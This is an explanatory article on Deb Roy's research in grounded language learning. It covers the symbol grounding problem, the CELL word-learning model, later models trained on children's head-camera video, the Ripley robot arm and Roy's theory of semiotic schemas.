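# Deb Roy's research on grounded language learning in robots and computational models

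## The problem of connecting words to the world

Deb Roy is a Canadian scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who, from the late 1990s, built computer programs and robots that learned or used words by tying them to sight, sound, touch and movement. Researchers use the term grounding for connecting a word to what it is about through perception, action or experience. A robot with a grounded word "heavy" links the word in some way to what its arm registers when it lifts a weight, while a program without grounding has only a definition made of other words.

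Roy studied computer engineering at the University of Waterloo, finished a doctorate at MIT in 1999 and has been on the faculty there since 2000 (O'Neill, *Can Technology Help Humans Listen?*). He headed the Cognitive Machines group at the MIT Media Lab. In *Q&A*, an interview with Dizikes (2026), Roy recalled building his case for tenure on language grounding, believing that understanding a word requires a physical body and life experience.

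### Harnad's dictionary

Suppose someone must learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner can keep looking them up forever without discovering what any of them means. Harnad (1990) used this example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* to illustrate the problem of how symbols can mean something to a system itself when only other symbols define them.

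In the difficult version of Harnad's example, someone who already speaks another language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something close to this, because they bring a first language and some idea of what people tend to write about. In the impossible version, Chinese has to be the learner's first language, and Harnad sees no way to learn it from the dictionary. A program given only symbols and rules is in the same position. Harnad adds in a footnote that the entire body of Chinese literature would leave the learner just as stuck.

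Stevan Harnad was criticizing programs that are symbol systems. He defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, that explicit rules combine and recombine purely by their shape, and that people can systematically interpret as being about something. The interpretation comes from the people. The philosopher John Searle had made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for matching characters. The person's replies would satisfy a Chinese speaker, even though the person understands none of them.

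Defenders of the symbolic view, including Jerry Fodor, argued that symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad objected that this leaves nearly everything unexplained. He considered picking out horses from the patterns of light that reach an eye to be most of the problem of cognition, not something that can be added afterwards as a peripheral device.

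In Harnad's sketch of a solution, an agent first forms copies of its sensory input, such as the many shapes that horses cast on the retina, and compares them to tell one horse from another. To recognise something as a horse, it must filter these copies down to the features that reliably separate horses from mules, giraffes and stones. The name "horse" is attached to that filter. If the agent has learned "stripes" in the same way, it could learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then identify a zebra the first time it saw one. Only a base set of words therefore needs a direct connection to the world, and the rest are grounded through that set. Harnad thought neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, were a natural candidate for learning the filters. He did not build such a system in the paper, and his account largely left out movement.

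The footnote about Chinese literature has become more important since 1990 because of large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text and can then converse and carry out tasks in language. It is not obvious whether Harnad's argument covers them. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he proposed them as the link between names and things. But the networks he had in mind took in sensory patterns, while LLMs learn mostly from text, which he thought useless on its own.

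He also wrote that, strictly, symbol grounding is a problem for theories of the mind and not for artificial intelligence in general, a limit that later discussions tend to omit. An automated dictionary, for example, can do its job whether or not its symbols mean anything to it. He allowed only that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. Roy's early work largely pursued that possibility.

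### Roy's case for grounding

In *Learning Visually Grounded Words and Syntax of Natural Spoken Language*, Roy (2002) adopted the arguments of Searle and Harnad. Roy wrote that to understand the concept of a hammer, a machine must recognise a hammer when it perceives one and know what a hammer is for, which involves action as well as sight. Roy also raised an engineering concern that people who write a machine's symbols by hand rely on intuitions about how their own minds work, which may be wrong. Relying on intuition matters little in chess or numerical computation, because people created those domains. For machines that deal with the natural world, Roy preferred to let physical constraints such as gravity, light and sound shape the design.

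In one of Roy's examples, a visual system may be able to combine red with a ball, or a ball with bouncing, but it cannot attach red to bouncing without an object. If words inherit the structure of perception, the machine needs no separate rule to exclude that last combination. Roy thought this kind of grounding was necessary, though not sufficient, for representations that would scale in human-like ways. He argued that it was necessary mostly by analogy with evolution, which shaped human minds in the physical world, so machines should take shape there too. The analogy is a fair reason to build such machines, but it falls well short of showing that no other route exists.

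Three years later, *Grounding words in perception and action* (Roy, 2005) reviewed the field in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Roy wrote that computational models had for decades defined words using other symbols, which made the definitions circular, like a dictionary's. People have less of this problem because they tie many words to physical experience: "round" to how round things look, "push" to the control of a movement, and "heavy" to how an object feels in the hand. The review's more distinctive claim is that a model with access to the physical world can explain some of the ways a word's meaning shifts with what people are talking about.

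The word "red" refers to different colours when it describes a car, hair, skin or wine. On a paint chart the wine might count as purple and the hair as orange, so a model that assigns the word one fixed region of colour will get several of them wrong. Roy turned to a model by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, which starts with a fixed typical colour for each word and then uses a linear transformation to project those colours into the narrower range that wines have.

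In an invented example that uses only lightness, on a scale from 0 to 100, typical black is at 0, typical red at 40 and typical white at 100, while wines run only from 20 to 80. The projection sends each value *x* to 20 + 0.6*x*, which puts black at 20, red at 44 and white at 80. A dark wine at 25 is 19 points from the projected red and 55 from the projected white, so a speaker who has only those two words for wine will call it red, however purple it looks. The same speaker will call a pale wine at 75 white, although nobody would call a wall of that colour white.

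Convention still partly determines the names. Catalan speakers call the dark wine black, which is consistent with the same numbers, and Spanish speakers call it *tinto*, "coloured". The model rules out a language in which people call the dark wines white and the pale ones red, because dark wines always lie farther from white than pale wines do.

A symbolic program could store the dictionary entry "red, of wine: dark and purplish", so this shift in the meaning of "red" is weaker evidence against symbolic definitions than it may appear. Roy rightly says only that purely symbolic models cannot easily explain such shifts. The entry would record the usage without explaining why it could not have been the other way round, which the geometry of colour does explain.

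The meaning of a spatial word such as "above" depends on geometric features that dictionaries do not list and few speakers could name. English speakers rate some arrangements as better examples of "the circle is above the block" than others. Terry Regier, who studied these ratings, considered two lines that might account for them, one joining the centres of mass of the two shapes and one joining their nearest points. Roy's review shows three arrangements, of which people rate the first best and the third worst. The line between nearest points has the same angle in the first two arrangements, so it cannot explain why people prefer the first. The line between centres has the same angle in the last two, so it cannot explain why people prefer the second to the third. Regier's model uses a weighted sum of the two measurements, and its output closely matched human judgements.

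Context is also a problem for Regier's model. A person might tell a robotic vacuum cleaner to "clean behind the couch" and later to "hide behind the couch". The first "behind" presumably means the whole strip of floor along the back of the couch, and the second any spot out of a person's view. The meaning depends on the purpose of the command, which a model based only on geometry cannot represent. Roy called this an important omission in Regier's model and others like it. His argument from context therefore applies to programs that link words only to perception as well as to symbolic ones, and it is part of why he went on to work on robots that act.

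The review acknowledges that the models covered only a small part of language: words for objects, properties, relations and actions in the physical world. Grammar and the social use of language remained open questions. Social use includes speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as asserting, requesting, promising or apologising. It is much harder to say what sensor would fix the meaning of "I promise" than that of "red", where a camera can help.

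### What earlier word-learning programs received ready-made

Infants start without a dictionary, which made them a natural model for Roy. *Learning words from sights and sounds* (Roy and Pentland, 2002) divides the infant's task into three problems. First, the infant has to discover where words are, because speech has no equivalent of the spaces between printed words. Second, it has to form categories for the words to name. Third, it has to work out which word goes with which category. This is hard because adults often talk about absent things and because any scene allows countless interpretations, a difficulty that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised in 1960. Earlier programs had addressed these problems separately.

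In 1989, Harrington, Watson and Cooper built a program that placed word boundaries wherever it found a sequence of three speech sounds that never occurs inside a word. It found 37 per cent of word boundaries, but it first had to be given a lexicon of 12,000 common English words. Michael Brent's 1999 program needed no lexicon. It considered the possible ways of dividing a whole body of speech into words and chose the most probable vocabulary, which amounts to choosing the shortest description of the speech. Each new word lengthens the vocabulary, but a word that recurs often shortens the rest of the description by more. Brent used real conversations between infants and caregivers, but the program worked from phonetic transcripts that people had made by listening to the recordings.

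Jeffrey Siskind's 1992 model learned what words mean by comparing the situations in which they were used. A learner who hears "ball" in the presence of a ball and a dog, and later in the presence of a ball and a cup, can infer from the two occasions together that the word probably refers to the ball. Siskind's model combined partial evidence of this kind across many utterances. However, it linked words to symbols for meanings, which someone had to provide. Sankar and Gorin's 1993 system came closer to perception. A person typed sentences about coloured shapes in a simulated world, and the system could attach the words to the shapes and colours themselves.

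Regier's 1996 model analyzed the scene in more depth than any of these. It was a neural network that learned "above", "through" and other spatial words, in several languages, from short line-drawing animations. Regier chose beforehand which geometrical features it could use. Each animation was labeled with the correct word, and the network never had to process the word's sound.

Roy and Pentland saw a gap in earlier work, because in every model they knew, people had coded the speech, the scene or both by hand before the program received them. Hand-coding was a reasonable way to isolate one problem at a time, and they described their own approach as compatible with it. But it removes much of what makes the infant's task hard, since no two utterances of a word sound quite alike and an object looks different from different angles. It also brings back Harnad's symbol grounding problem. When a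 researcher looks at a toy and enters the symbol BALL, the researcher has done the recognising, and the program only relates one symbol to another.

A program that searches for words in sound alone cannot use visual clues. A stretch of sound that keeps recurring when a ball is present is a good candidate for a word meaning "ball". Finding words and learning their meanings together might therefore be easier than doing either alone. Roy and Pentland tested this idea using microphone recordings and camera images instead of transcripts and labels.

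### The work in outline

- 2002: Roy and Pentland publish CELL (Cross-channel Early Lexical Learning), a model that learns words from recorded speech paired with images of objects.
- 2004: Roy and colleagues describe the mental model of Ripley, a robot arm that carries out spoken requests about objects on a table.
- 2005: Roy sets out the theory of semiotic schemas, structured beliefs that link what an agent senses, what it can do and what it expects to follow.
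- 2006 to 2009: Roy records the early life of his son at home, with 11 cameras and 14 microphones by the count in ideacity's *Deb Roy*. O'Neill puts the total at 240,000 hours of audio and video.
- February 2026: *The Atlantic* publishes Roy's *Words Without Consequence* (2026), on LLMs and speech that has no speaker behind it. Roy by this time directs the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, which works on public dialogue.
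- October 2026: Dizikes interviews Roy about a further essay, "Who stands behind the words?", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which asks that some person be answerable for text that AI helps to write.

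## CELL: learning words from speech and images

CELL looks for stretches of speech that tend to occur when a particular kind of shape is in view. Its input is a series of spoken utterances, each paired with images of a single object. Its output is a list of lexical items, each of which pairs a class of speech sounds with a class of shapes.

### From sounds and images to candidate words

To tell that two recordings of "ball" are alike, CELL first passes the speech through a neural network. For each hundredth of a second, the network estimates how likely the sound is to be each of 39 English phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another) or silence. On test recordings, Roy and Pentland found that the network classified slightly under 60 per cent of these intervals correctly. They considered this good enough, because CELL only has to detect whether two stretches of speech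 resemble each other. It builds a small statistical model from the most likely phoneme sequence of each stretch, and counts two stretches as close if each model fits the other stretch's sound nearly as well as its own.

CELL separates the object in an image from the background and finds the points along the object's outline. For every pair of points, it records the distance between them, relative to the object's size, and the angle between the edges there. It represents the shape as a histogram of how often each combination of distance and angle occurs. The histogram stays the same if the object moves, changes size or turns within the picture. CELL measures the distance between two histograms *x* and *y* by adding up (*x* − *y*)² / (*x* + *y*) over all their bins. It stores 15 views of each object and adds the histogram distances for the four views that match best.

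The utterances and shapes enter a short-term memory that holds five pairs, or about ten seconds of speech. Each time a new pair arrives, the oldest drops out and a filter searches for any stretch of speech that recurs with a similar shape. The stretch must start and end at a phoneme boundary and contain a vowel. CELL discards whatever does not recur. Suppose a mother says "look at the ball" and soon afterwards "the ball is rolling", with a ball in play both times. The filter copies "ball" and the ball's shape into long-term memory as a candidate word, but it may also copy "the" with the same shape.

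A memory of five utterances is a compromise, since a larger memory takes much more computation to search. Roy and Pentland checked the choice on transcripts of 20 other families at play, which contained 615 different words for things a child could perceive. Of these words, 21.6 per cent recurred within a window of five utterances, compared with 15.6 per cent within two and 27.5 per cent within twenty. They took this as support for the method. Even if the filter recognised every sound perfectly, though, it would miss nearly four-fifths of such words in those transcripts.

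### Scoring the candidates

CELL uses mutual information to separate words like "ball" from words like "the". Mutual information measures how much knowing whether a certain sound occurred helps predict whether a certain shape was in view. CELL takes one candidate as a prototype, for example one recording of "dog" paired with one set of views of a toy dog, and gives it two radii. The sound radius sets how far another recording may differ from the prototype and still count as the same word. The shape radius does the same for objects.

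CELL then compares the prototype with every candidate in long-term memory. The variable *A* is 1 if a candidate's sound falls within the sound radius and 0 if it does not, and *V* is the equivalent for shape. The mutual information between them is:

I(A; V) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(A = i, V = j) × log₂ [ P(A = i, V = j) / ( P(A = i) × P(V = j) ) ]

Here *i* and *j* are each 0 or 1, and CELL estimates the probabilities by counting candidates. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if sound and shape were independent. If they were independent, every fraction would be 1, so every logarithm and the total would be 0.

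In an invented example, long-term memory holds 100 candidates, and a recording of "dog" matches 10 of them by sound and 15 by shape. Of the 100, 9 match both ways, 1 by sound only, 6 by shape only and 84 not at all. If sound and shape were unrelated, only about 1.5 would match both ways. The four groups contribute 0.233, −0.031, −0.070 and 0.113 bits, respectively, to the mutual information, which totals about 0.245 bits.

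A recording of "yeah" also matches 10 candidates by sound and 15 by shape, but only 2 by both, because people say "yeah" whichever toy is out. Chance alone would give 1.5 matches by both, so the mutual information is only about 0.0015 bits. CELL accepts only "dog" as a word if the threshold is anywhere between the two scores.

CELL is not given the radii in advance, so it searches for the two values that give the highest score. In the example, a sound radius wide enough to take in all 100 candidates would reduce the score for "dog" to zero, because a match that always occurs gives no information about the shape. A radius so narrow that the recording matched only itself would give about 0.028 bits, because nearly all the dog shapes would then be paired with sounds that do not match. The best radius lies between these extremes. Because CELL chooses the sound and shape radii together, the shapes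 help determine which pronunciations count as "dog", and the pronunciations help determine which shapes count as dogs.

If the best score passes a threshold, the candidate and its radii become a lexical item, and CELL removes the other candidates that match it in both sound and shape. Roy (2003), in *Grounded Spoken Language Acquisition*, reports setting the threshold by hand to get the best performance.

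### Six caregivers and 42 toys

Roy and Pentland tested CELL on the speech of six caregivers playing with their infants, who were 8 to 11 months old and could not yet say single words. Each pair played in six sessions over two days. Every session had a new set of seven toys: a ball, a dog, a shoe, a key, a horse, a car and a truck. The caregivers took out one toy at a time, and nobody asked them to teach words. They produced about 1,300 utterances each, many of them like "Look at it go!", and only about one word in 13 referred directly to an object. Roy adds that fewer than 30 per cent of the utterances named the toy in play.

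CELL processed each caregiver's speech separately, and the researchers judged the 15 highest-scoring items from each by hand. They asked whether the item started and ended at word boundaries, and whether it was a single English word, allowing for an attached "the" or a missing consonant at either end. They also asked whether the shape fitted the word's meaning. For comparison, they ran a program that ignored the images and picked out the sounds that recurred most often.

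| Measure | CELL, average | Sound only, average | CELL, lowest to highest caregiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word boundaries | 28% | 7% | 17% to 54% |
| Single word found | 72% | 31% | 50% to 92% |
| Correct meaning | 57% | 13% | 25% to 84% |

CELL scored higher than the sound-only program for every caregiver on every measure, except that for one caregiver it got the boundaries right in 20 per cent of items and the sound-only program did so in 33 per cent. The large gap in meaning is not surprising, since the sound-only program paired each item with whichever toy was out at the time. The gap in finding words is better evidence for the idea behind CELL, because the images helped with a task that seems to involve only sound.

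The sound-only program was a fairly weak baseline, though. Roy calls it a rough approximation of programs, such as Brent's, that search for the most compact vocabulary. Roy and Pentland accept that cues from rhythm, stress and typical sound sequences might have improved it. It still found some plausible first words that CELL missed, including "go", "no" and "baby".

The percentages also make the vocabulary sound larger than it was. For the caregiver with the best score on meaning, the researchers left out two of the 15 items, engine noises and barking, because their boundaries were too hard to judge. Eleven of the other 13 had the correct meaning, but three of those were "key", two were "ball" and two were "shoe", and "fire" counted as correct because it went with a fire truck. CELL's best 15 items therefore included names for five of the seven kinds of toy.

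### How raw the input was

Roy and Pentland describe CELL as learning from raw sensory input without human transcription or labelling. This is true of the word learning itself, since nobody marked where the words were in the speech or which shapes belonged together, but people had already done considerable work before that stage.

The phoneme network was trained on TIMIT, a collection of American English recordings transcribed phonetically by people, so CELL started with the sound categories of English. Roy and Pentland justify this by noting that six-month-old infants already distinguish the sounds of their own language. This is reasonable for a model of word learning, but CELL does not explain how infants learn those sounds.

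The images involved a bigger simplification. The researchers photographed each of the 42 toys separately from 209 positions, using a camera on a robotic arm, rather than taking images from the play sessions. They used video of the sessions only to see which toy was in play, then paired each utterance with 15 random views of that toy, alone against a plain background. CELL therefore never had to work out which of several things a caregiver was talking about. It also could not represent colour, size or texture in this experiment, so shape was the only property a word could name.

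Even these images were hard to sort. Some trucks looked less alike than a horse and a dog, and a simple distance cut-off would have been wrong 30.2 per cent of the time about whether two objects were of the same kind.

Roy and Pentland acknowledge nearly all of these simplifications. They write that a more realistic CELL would need to select the right object in a cluttered scene, which they regard as extremely difficult, partly because it depends on what the caregiver intends. They defend the restriction to shape by citing evidence that young children prefer to apply new names to shapes, and they mention earlier experiments in which CELL also learned colour words. They concede that ten seconds may be an optimistic estimate of an infant's short-term memory. One simplification, treating the infants as looking at the toy throughout, probably made CELL's task harder, because the infants often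 looked elsewhere and caregivers may have named the toy less at those moments.

CELL learned from real speech and staged pictures, and the researchers decided which pictures went with which speech. It was still an advance on its hand-coded predecessors because the program had to find both the word and the category.

### Toco and DESCRIBER

Roy also built CELL into Toco, a robot with a camera in one eye and a beak that moved as it spoke. A person taught it by showing it objects and describing them. Toco could then name a new object, or look at whichever object best fitted a phrase such as "brown dog". This version learned colours as well as shapes. It also learned from one person's 100 utterances about eight objects that English speakers put the colour word first. It might call an apple a "red ball", even if nobody had ever used those two words together.

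Roy did not consider CELL's lexical items to be symbols. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so nothing in a lexical item marks whether the sound is the name for the shape or the reverse.

DESCRIBER, which Roy presented alongside CELL in 2002, came closer to using symbols because it learned how words combine. A person gave descriptions that picked out one rectangle in each of about 500 computer-generated scenes of ten coloured rectangles. DESCRIBER grouped the words into classes by assuming that words in the same description, such as "large" and "red", probably belong to different classes, and that words that go with similar visual features probably belong to the same one. It then learned the order of the classes, so after encountering "large blue square" it could produce "small red rectangle".

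To describe a new scene, DESCRIBER composed a short phrase and calculated how well it fitted the other rectangles. If the phrase fitted another rectangle too well, DESCRIBER added a landmark, as in "the dark green rectangle above the light green rectangle". Four judges picked the right rectangle 81.3 per cent of the time from DESCRIBER's descriptions and 89.8 per cent from the human teacher's.

DESCRIBER succeeded with grammar, but its input was less realistic. Someone transcribed the spoken descriptions by hand, and the system took the size, position and colour of each rectangle directly from the software that drew it. Roy also pointed out that neither system could act on its surroundings, and planned to address this with a new robot.

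### Learning from a child's own view

Roy and Pentland left out cluttered scenes, which are central to more recent work. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours and provided 600,000 frames paired with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

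Their model uses one neural network to turn a frame into a list of numbers and another to turn an utterance into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and less alike when they do not. Like CELL, the model learns from what occurs together more often than apart. Roy and Pentland chose to describe shapes by their outlines, but this model's visual network learned its own features from the child's video.

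In the main test, the model received a word and had to choose among four frames from the child's recordings. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time across 22 categories, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the utterances among the frames before training, it scored only 26.7 per cent, so the learning depended on the link between what people said and what the child saw. The model did much worse on new photographs of objects against a white background, scoring 34.7 per cent across 64 categories. It also wrongly associated "hand" with sand; people mostly mentioned the child's hand while the child was playing in sand.

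Vong and colleagues acknowledge that transcripts gave their model the word boundaries, which CELL had to find in the speech. The 2024 model used real views of a child's surroundings but simplified speech to written words, while CELL used real speech but simplified the visual input to staged pictures. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) reported that the 2024 model also contains visual concepts that nobody named in the transcribed speech it learned from.

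A result from one child might reflect something unusual about that child's recordings. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, therefore trained separate models on automatically transcribed recordings from three children, some 500 hours in total. On 41 categories, the best models for the three children scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. On the white-background photographs, two of the children's models reached only 30 and 28 per cent. The basic finding held for all three children, but the models were weak at recognising new examples.

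Vong and Lake attribute the differences between children mainly to how many utterances clearly match what is in view. In the lowest-scoring child's recordings, the parents were often discussing something else. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because two children had almost the same score, 49 and 51 per cent, although the first had little more than a third as many well-matched pairs as the second.

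*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on the same point from 2,441 hours of video of 48 children. An AI model classified about 10 per cent of the frames as showing something the accompanying utterance referred to, though a check against human ratings suggested the true figure was about 16 per cent. Training on these matched pairs alone gave 88.8 per cent accuracy on a four-choice test of 60 common objects, compared with 81.6 per cent for training on the whole collection. Removing the matched pairs sharply reduced accuracy. Most of what people say around a child seems to be of little use for learning object names in this way, as was the case for most of the caregivers' words in CELL's experiment.

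Both scores depended on a visual network that had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. Models that learned to see only from the children's video did far worse. Frank and colleagues conclude that a learner can pick up object names from repeated pairings, provided it already sees well. They also found that children start more slowly than the models and then improve much faster during their second year.

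Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) reported weaker results in *EgoBabyVLM*, where two standard types of vision-language model scored near chance with 863 hours of video from an earlier release of the same collection. But their test was broader, covering adjectives and grammar as well as nouns. Together, the two studies suggest that learning from pairings works for common nouns but not yet for much else.

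Other researchers have changed how the models learn. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a model that first picks out possible objects and follows them briefly around each utterance, which addresses the selection problem Roy and Pentland described. The model improved on the 2024 model by a modest 2.6 percentage points.

The model in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) learns from a continuous stream of one child's experience, whereas the 2024 model went over its data many times. The 2026 paper cites Bowers, who argued in 2025 that such differences from how children learn undermine any conclusions about human cognition. CELL is less exposed to this objection because it processed utterances in their original order and kept only what recurred.

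These head-camera models still learn from text. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) reviews a separate line of research, in which models learn from the sound of speech together with images. According to the review, visual context may allow a learner to pick out words from continuous speech without a separate mechanism for finding their boundaries. Roy and Pentland built CELL to test this possibility. Vong and Lake name learning from raw speech as a natural next step for the head-camera models.

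## Ripley and the theory of semiotic schemas

CELL could learn to associate sounds with shapes, but it could not pick up objects, keep track of them once they left its camera's view, or work out how they looked to someone else. Roy's group at MIT built the robot Ripley in the early 2000s to do these things.

### The robot and its mental model

Ripley was a robotic arm mounted on a table, with a gripper at the end that doubled as its head. It had a small camera on either side of the gripper, touch sensors on the fingers, and sensors in the joints for position and force. A person sat across the table and spoke into a microphone. *Coupling Perception and Simulation*, by Hsiao, Mavridis and Roy, describes how a person could also teach Ripley a gesture by moving the arm like a puppet while its motors cancelled the pull of gravity.

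Because the cameras moved with the gripper, objects shifted in the image or left it whenever Ripley moved. Roy, Hsiao and Mavridis dealt with this in *Mental Imagery for a Conversational Robot* by giving Ripley a mental model, a three-dimensional physics simulation of the table, the objects, the robot's own body and the person. To find what a word referred to, Ripley's program searched this simulation instead of searching the camera image directly.

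To keep the simulation up to date, the program picks out coloured regions against a known background 15 times a second. It then has to decide which regions in successive frames belong to the same object. For each possible pair it calculates a distance:

d = α·d_p + β·d_s + (1 − α − β)·d_c

Here d_p is the distance between the centres of the two regions, d_s is their difference in size, and d_c is their difference in colour. The researchers set the weights α and β by hand. The program chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance.

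Each region has a confidence score that starts at 0, rises with every match and falls with every miss. A region enters the simulation only when its score passes 0.9. If each match closed a tenth of the remaining gap to 1 (an invented rate), a new object would need 22 matches in a row, or about a second and a half. The delay keeps most shadows and camera noise from being added to the simulation as objects.

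Ripley used only one camera for this, so it could not measure depth directly. The program assumed that every object rested on the table and modelled each one as a sphere of a single colour. It ignored the camera's images while the arm was moving and for half a second afterwards. An object that dropped out of view stayed in the simulation, and the program deleted it only if the camera returned to the spot and repeatedly detected nothing there.

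The program can also draw the simulated scene from any position, which lets it distinguish "my left" from "your left". When a person says "on my left", the program places a virtual camera where the face detector located the person. For "on your left", it places the camera at Ripley's head. The program then measures "left" in the resulting picture, using Regier's two angles between shapes and the shortest distance between their edges. If the person doesn't specify a point of view, the program uses the person's.

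### From a spoken request to a movement

In *Ripley, Hand Me the Cup!*, Roy, Hsiao and colleagues trace the command "Pick up the large green cup to the left of the blue plate" through the system. A speech recogniser produces the most likely sequence of words, and a parser works out how they fit together. The program starts with "cup" and collects every object whose shape fits. It ranks these by how green they are, drops the poor matches, and applies "large" to the rest. It finds candidates for "blue plate" in the same way. It then uses "to the left of" to select the best pair, one object from each group, and passes the cup to the procedure for "pick up".

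That procedure is a chain of checks and movements. Ripley checks that the cup is in view, extends its head until the cup looks large in the camera image, closes the gripper until the touch sensors respond, and pulls back. If a check fails, it repeats the previous movement once and then gives up. The system uses this chain both to pick things up and as its whole definition of the verb "pick up".

For Ripley, the meaning of "heavy" depends on the action of lifting. The program adds up the forces on the joints while Ripley lifts an object, and it has learned from examples which totals go with "heavy" and which with "light". If someone asks for "the heavy one" and Ripley has not yet lifted the objects, it lifts them to find out. Colour words work similarly, except that the action is turning to look at the object.

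For each object, the program picks whichever word of a given type fits best, so the boundary between "heavy" and "light" never moves. Roy and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is the same weakness in handling context that Roy found in other models in his 2005 review.

If nothing fits a request, Ripley says "sorry, not found". If several objects fit, it asks, for example, "which red one?". Both papers describe a working demonstration but give no success rates. Roy and colleagues call their application of the mental model too preliminary for formal performance analysis, and trace most errors to the colour-based vision, the hand-set parameters and the speech recogniser. They write that Ripley could understand references to unseen objects only "in principle", because they had not yet programmed the virtual camera to search for such objects.

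### An object Ripley had only been told about

In *Grounded Situation Models for Robots*, Mavridis and Roy extended the mental model to take in information from speech as well as from the senses. This is difficult because the two differ in how much detail they provide. A glance at a cup gives its size, colour and position, while the sentence "there is a cup on the table" gives almost none of this.

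They solved this by storing each property in three linked forms. The first is a probability distribution over everything the sensors might measure, such as every position on the table. The second is a single value, which the arm needs to reach somewhere. The third is a set of probabilities for words such as "left", "center" and "right". A change in the measurements updates the word probabilities, and vice versa.

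In one demonstration, a person tells Ripley "there is a blue object at the left" while that side of the table is out of view. The program gives "blue" and "left" a probability of 1 and spreads the object's possible position evenly over the left of the table. The person hasn't mentioned size, so every size stays equally likely. Ripley answers "blue" when asked the object's colour and "I have no idea" when asked how big it is. When Ripley then turns and sees the object, the program narrows the position to a point, and Ripley answers the question about size with "small".

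The program uses the same method to represent information going out of date. While an object is out of sight, the program gradually spreads the object's probable position over the surrounding area, since someone may have moved it. Ripley's answer to "where is it?" becomes less certain, changing from "at the center" to "most probably at the center" and eventually to "I have no idea". The program also stores past states of the scene, so it can answer questions about what colour an object was when another one appeared.

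Mavridis and Roy evaluated the system with the Token Test, in which examiners assess children's understanding of language by asking them to move tokens around a table. They report that Ripley could pass two of the test's five progressively harder parts, but they give no score or number of trials. This is the only result on a standard test in the main papers on Ripley. The vocabulary was tiny, with three colours, three sizes and five locations.

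### What a semiotic schema is

Roy wrote the theory after building several of these systems, partly so he could describe them all in the same way. *Semiotic Schemas* (Roy, 2005) draws on semiotics, the study of signs, and particularly on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a sign stands for something to somebody. For example, light reflected from a cup is a sign of the cup only for an agent that can interpret it. The idea that agents interpret experience through structures they already have comes from schema theory, which Roy traces back to Immanuel Kant. Roy also builds on Gary Drescher's use of such structures to represent an object as a set of expected interactions.

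The theory has a stricter definition of grounding than Roy's earlier work. A robot's belief that a cup is on the table counts as grounded if the cup caused the belief and the belief predicts what will happen when the robot acts. Roy writes that Harnad's 1990 proposal and his own earlier systems covered only the causal part. He objects that an inner picture of a cup still needs an interpreter, and if the interpreter just makes another picture, the problem repeats endlessly. A prediction avoids this because the robot can check it against its sensors. Roy presents this account of grounding as a working definition. It explains how a robot can discover a mistake, but it may not settle whether the cup means anything to the robot.

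By this definition, the blue object that Ripley had only been told about was not directly grounded until the robot looked at it. Roy does not require every belief to be directly grounded, since people learn most of what they know from others, and a community can rely on a few members who have checked something for themselves. But he holds that each agent needs some basic concepts that it has grounded without help, like Harnad's base set of words.

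Roy distinguishes three classes of sign:

- Natural signs are patterns that physical laws produce, such as the light from a cup.
- Indexical signs locate something in space or time, such as the joint angles at which the gripper touches the cup.
- Intentional signs are patterns that an agent produces for a purpose, above all speech.

In the theory, a belief is a stored distribution that can serve as both a memory and a prediction. Beliefs can be analog, covering a continuous range such as all possible colours, or categorical, covering a fixed set of outcomes such as "cup" or "ball", or the success or failure of a movement. A schema is a network of beliefs joined by six kinds of link, which Roy calls projections.

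| Projection | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Takes a measurement | Height and width of a region in the image |
| Action | Makes a movement and registers success or failure | Closing the gripper |
| Transformer | Converts one measurement into another | Height times width, for "large" |
| Categorizer | Sorts a measurement into a class | A shape into the class for cups |
| Intentional | Connects a word to a schema by convention | "Cup" to the cup schema |
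| Generator | Turns a class back into a signal | The word "cup" into sound |

Roy's schema for a cup has two paths that start from the same location. On the first path, the robot looks there and expects to see a cup-shaped region. On the second, it reaches there, closes its gripper, expects a firm grip and can then move the cup elsewhere. The second path is also the schema for "lift", so "lift the cup" selects one of the actions that make up the cup. A photograph lying on the table has the same schema as a solid object, except that the robot expects the reach to fail.

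A failed grasp should therefore make the robot less confident that it has found a cup. Roy does not specify a formula for this, but Bayes' rule can illustrate it with invented numbers. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the object being a cup and 0.2 to it being a photograph of one, and that grasping fails 10 per cent of the time with cups and always with photographs. After one failure, the probability of a cup is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1), or about 0.29, and after a second it is about 0.04.

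Real failures are harder to interpret than this. In a sample conversation in *A Mechanistic Model of Three Facets of Meaning* (Roy, 2007), Ripley tries three times to pick up a red cup and fails because the cup is too slippery. When one action leaves several possible explanations, the theory has the robot choose another action for which those explanations predict different results. For example, a circle seen from above could be a ball, a can or a disc, and the robot could tell which by leaning over for a side view.

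A speech act works on the same schemas. "There is a cup on the table" creates a cup schema, much as seeing a cup would, but leaves the colour and exact position unspecified. "Put the cup on the plate" sets a goal for where the cup should be relative to the plate, and the robot has to plan movements to achieve it.

Roy points out several gaps in the theory. A schema stands for something that exists, so "there are no cups here" has no natural representation. The cup schema also does not represent that cups hold things, although Roy had written in 2002 that understanding a hammer includes knowing what it is for. The theory covers only literal descriptions and requests, so it does not account for promises or apologies.

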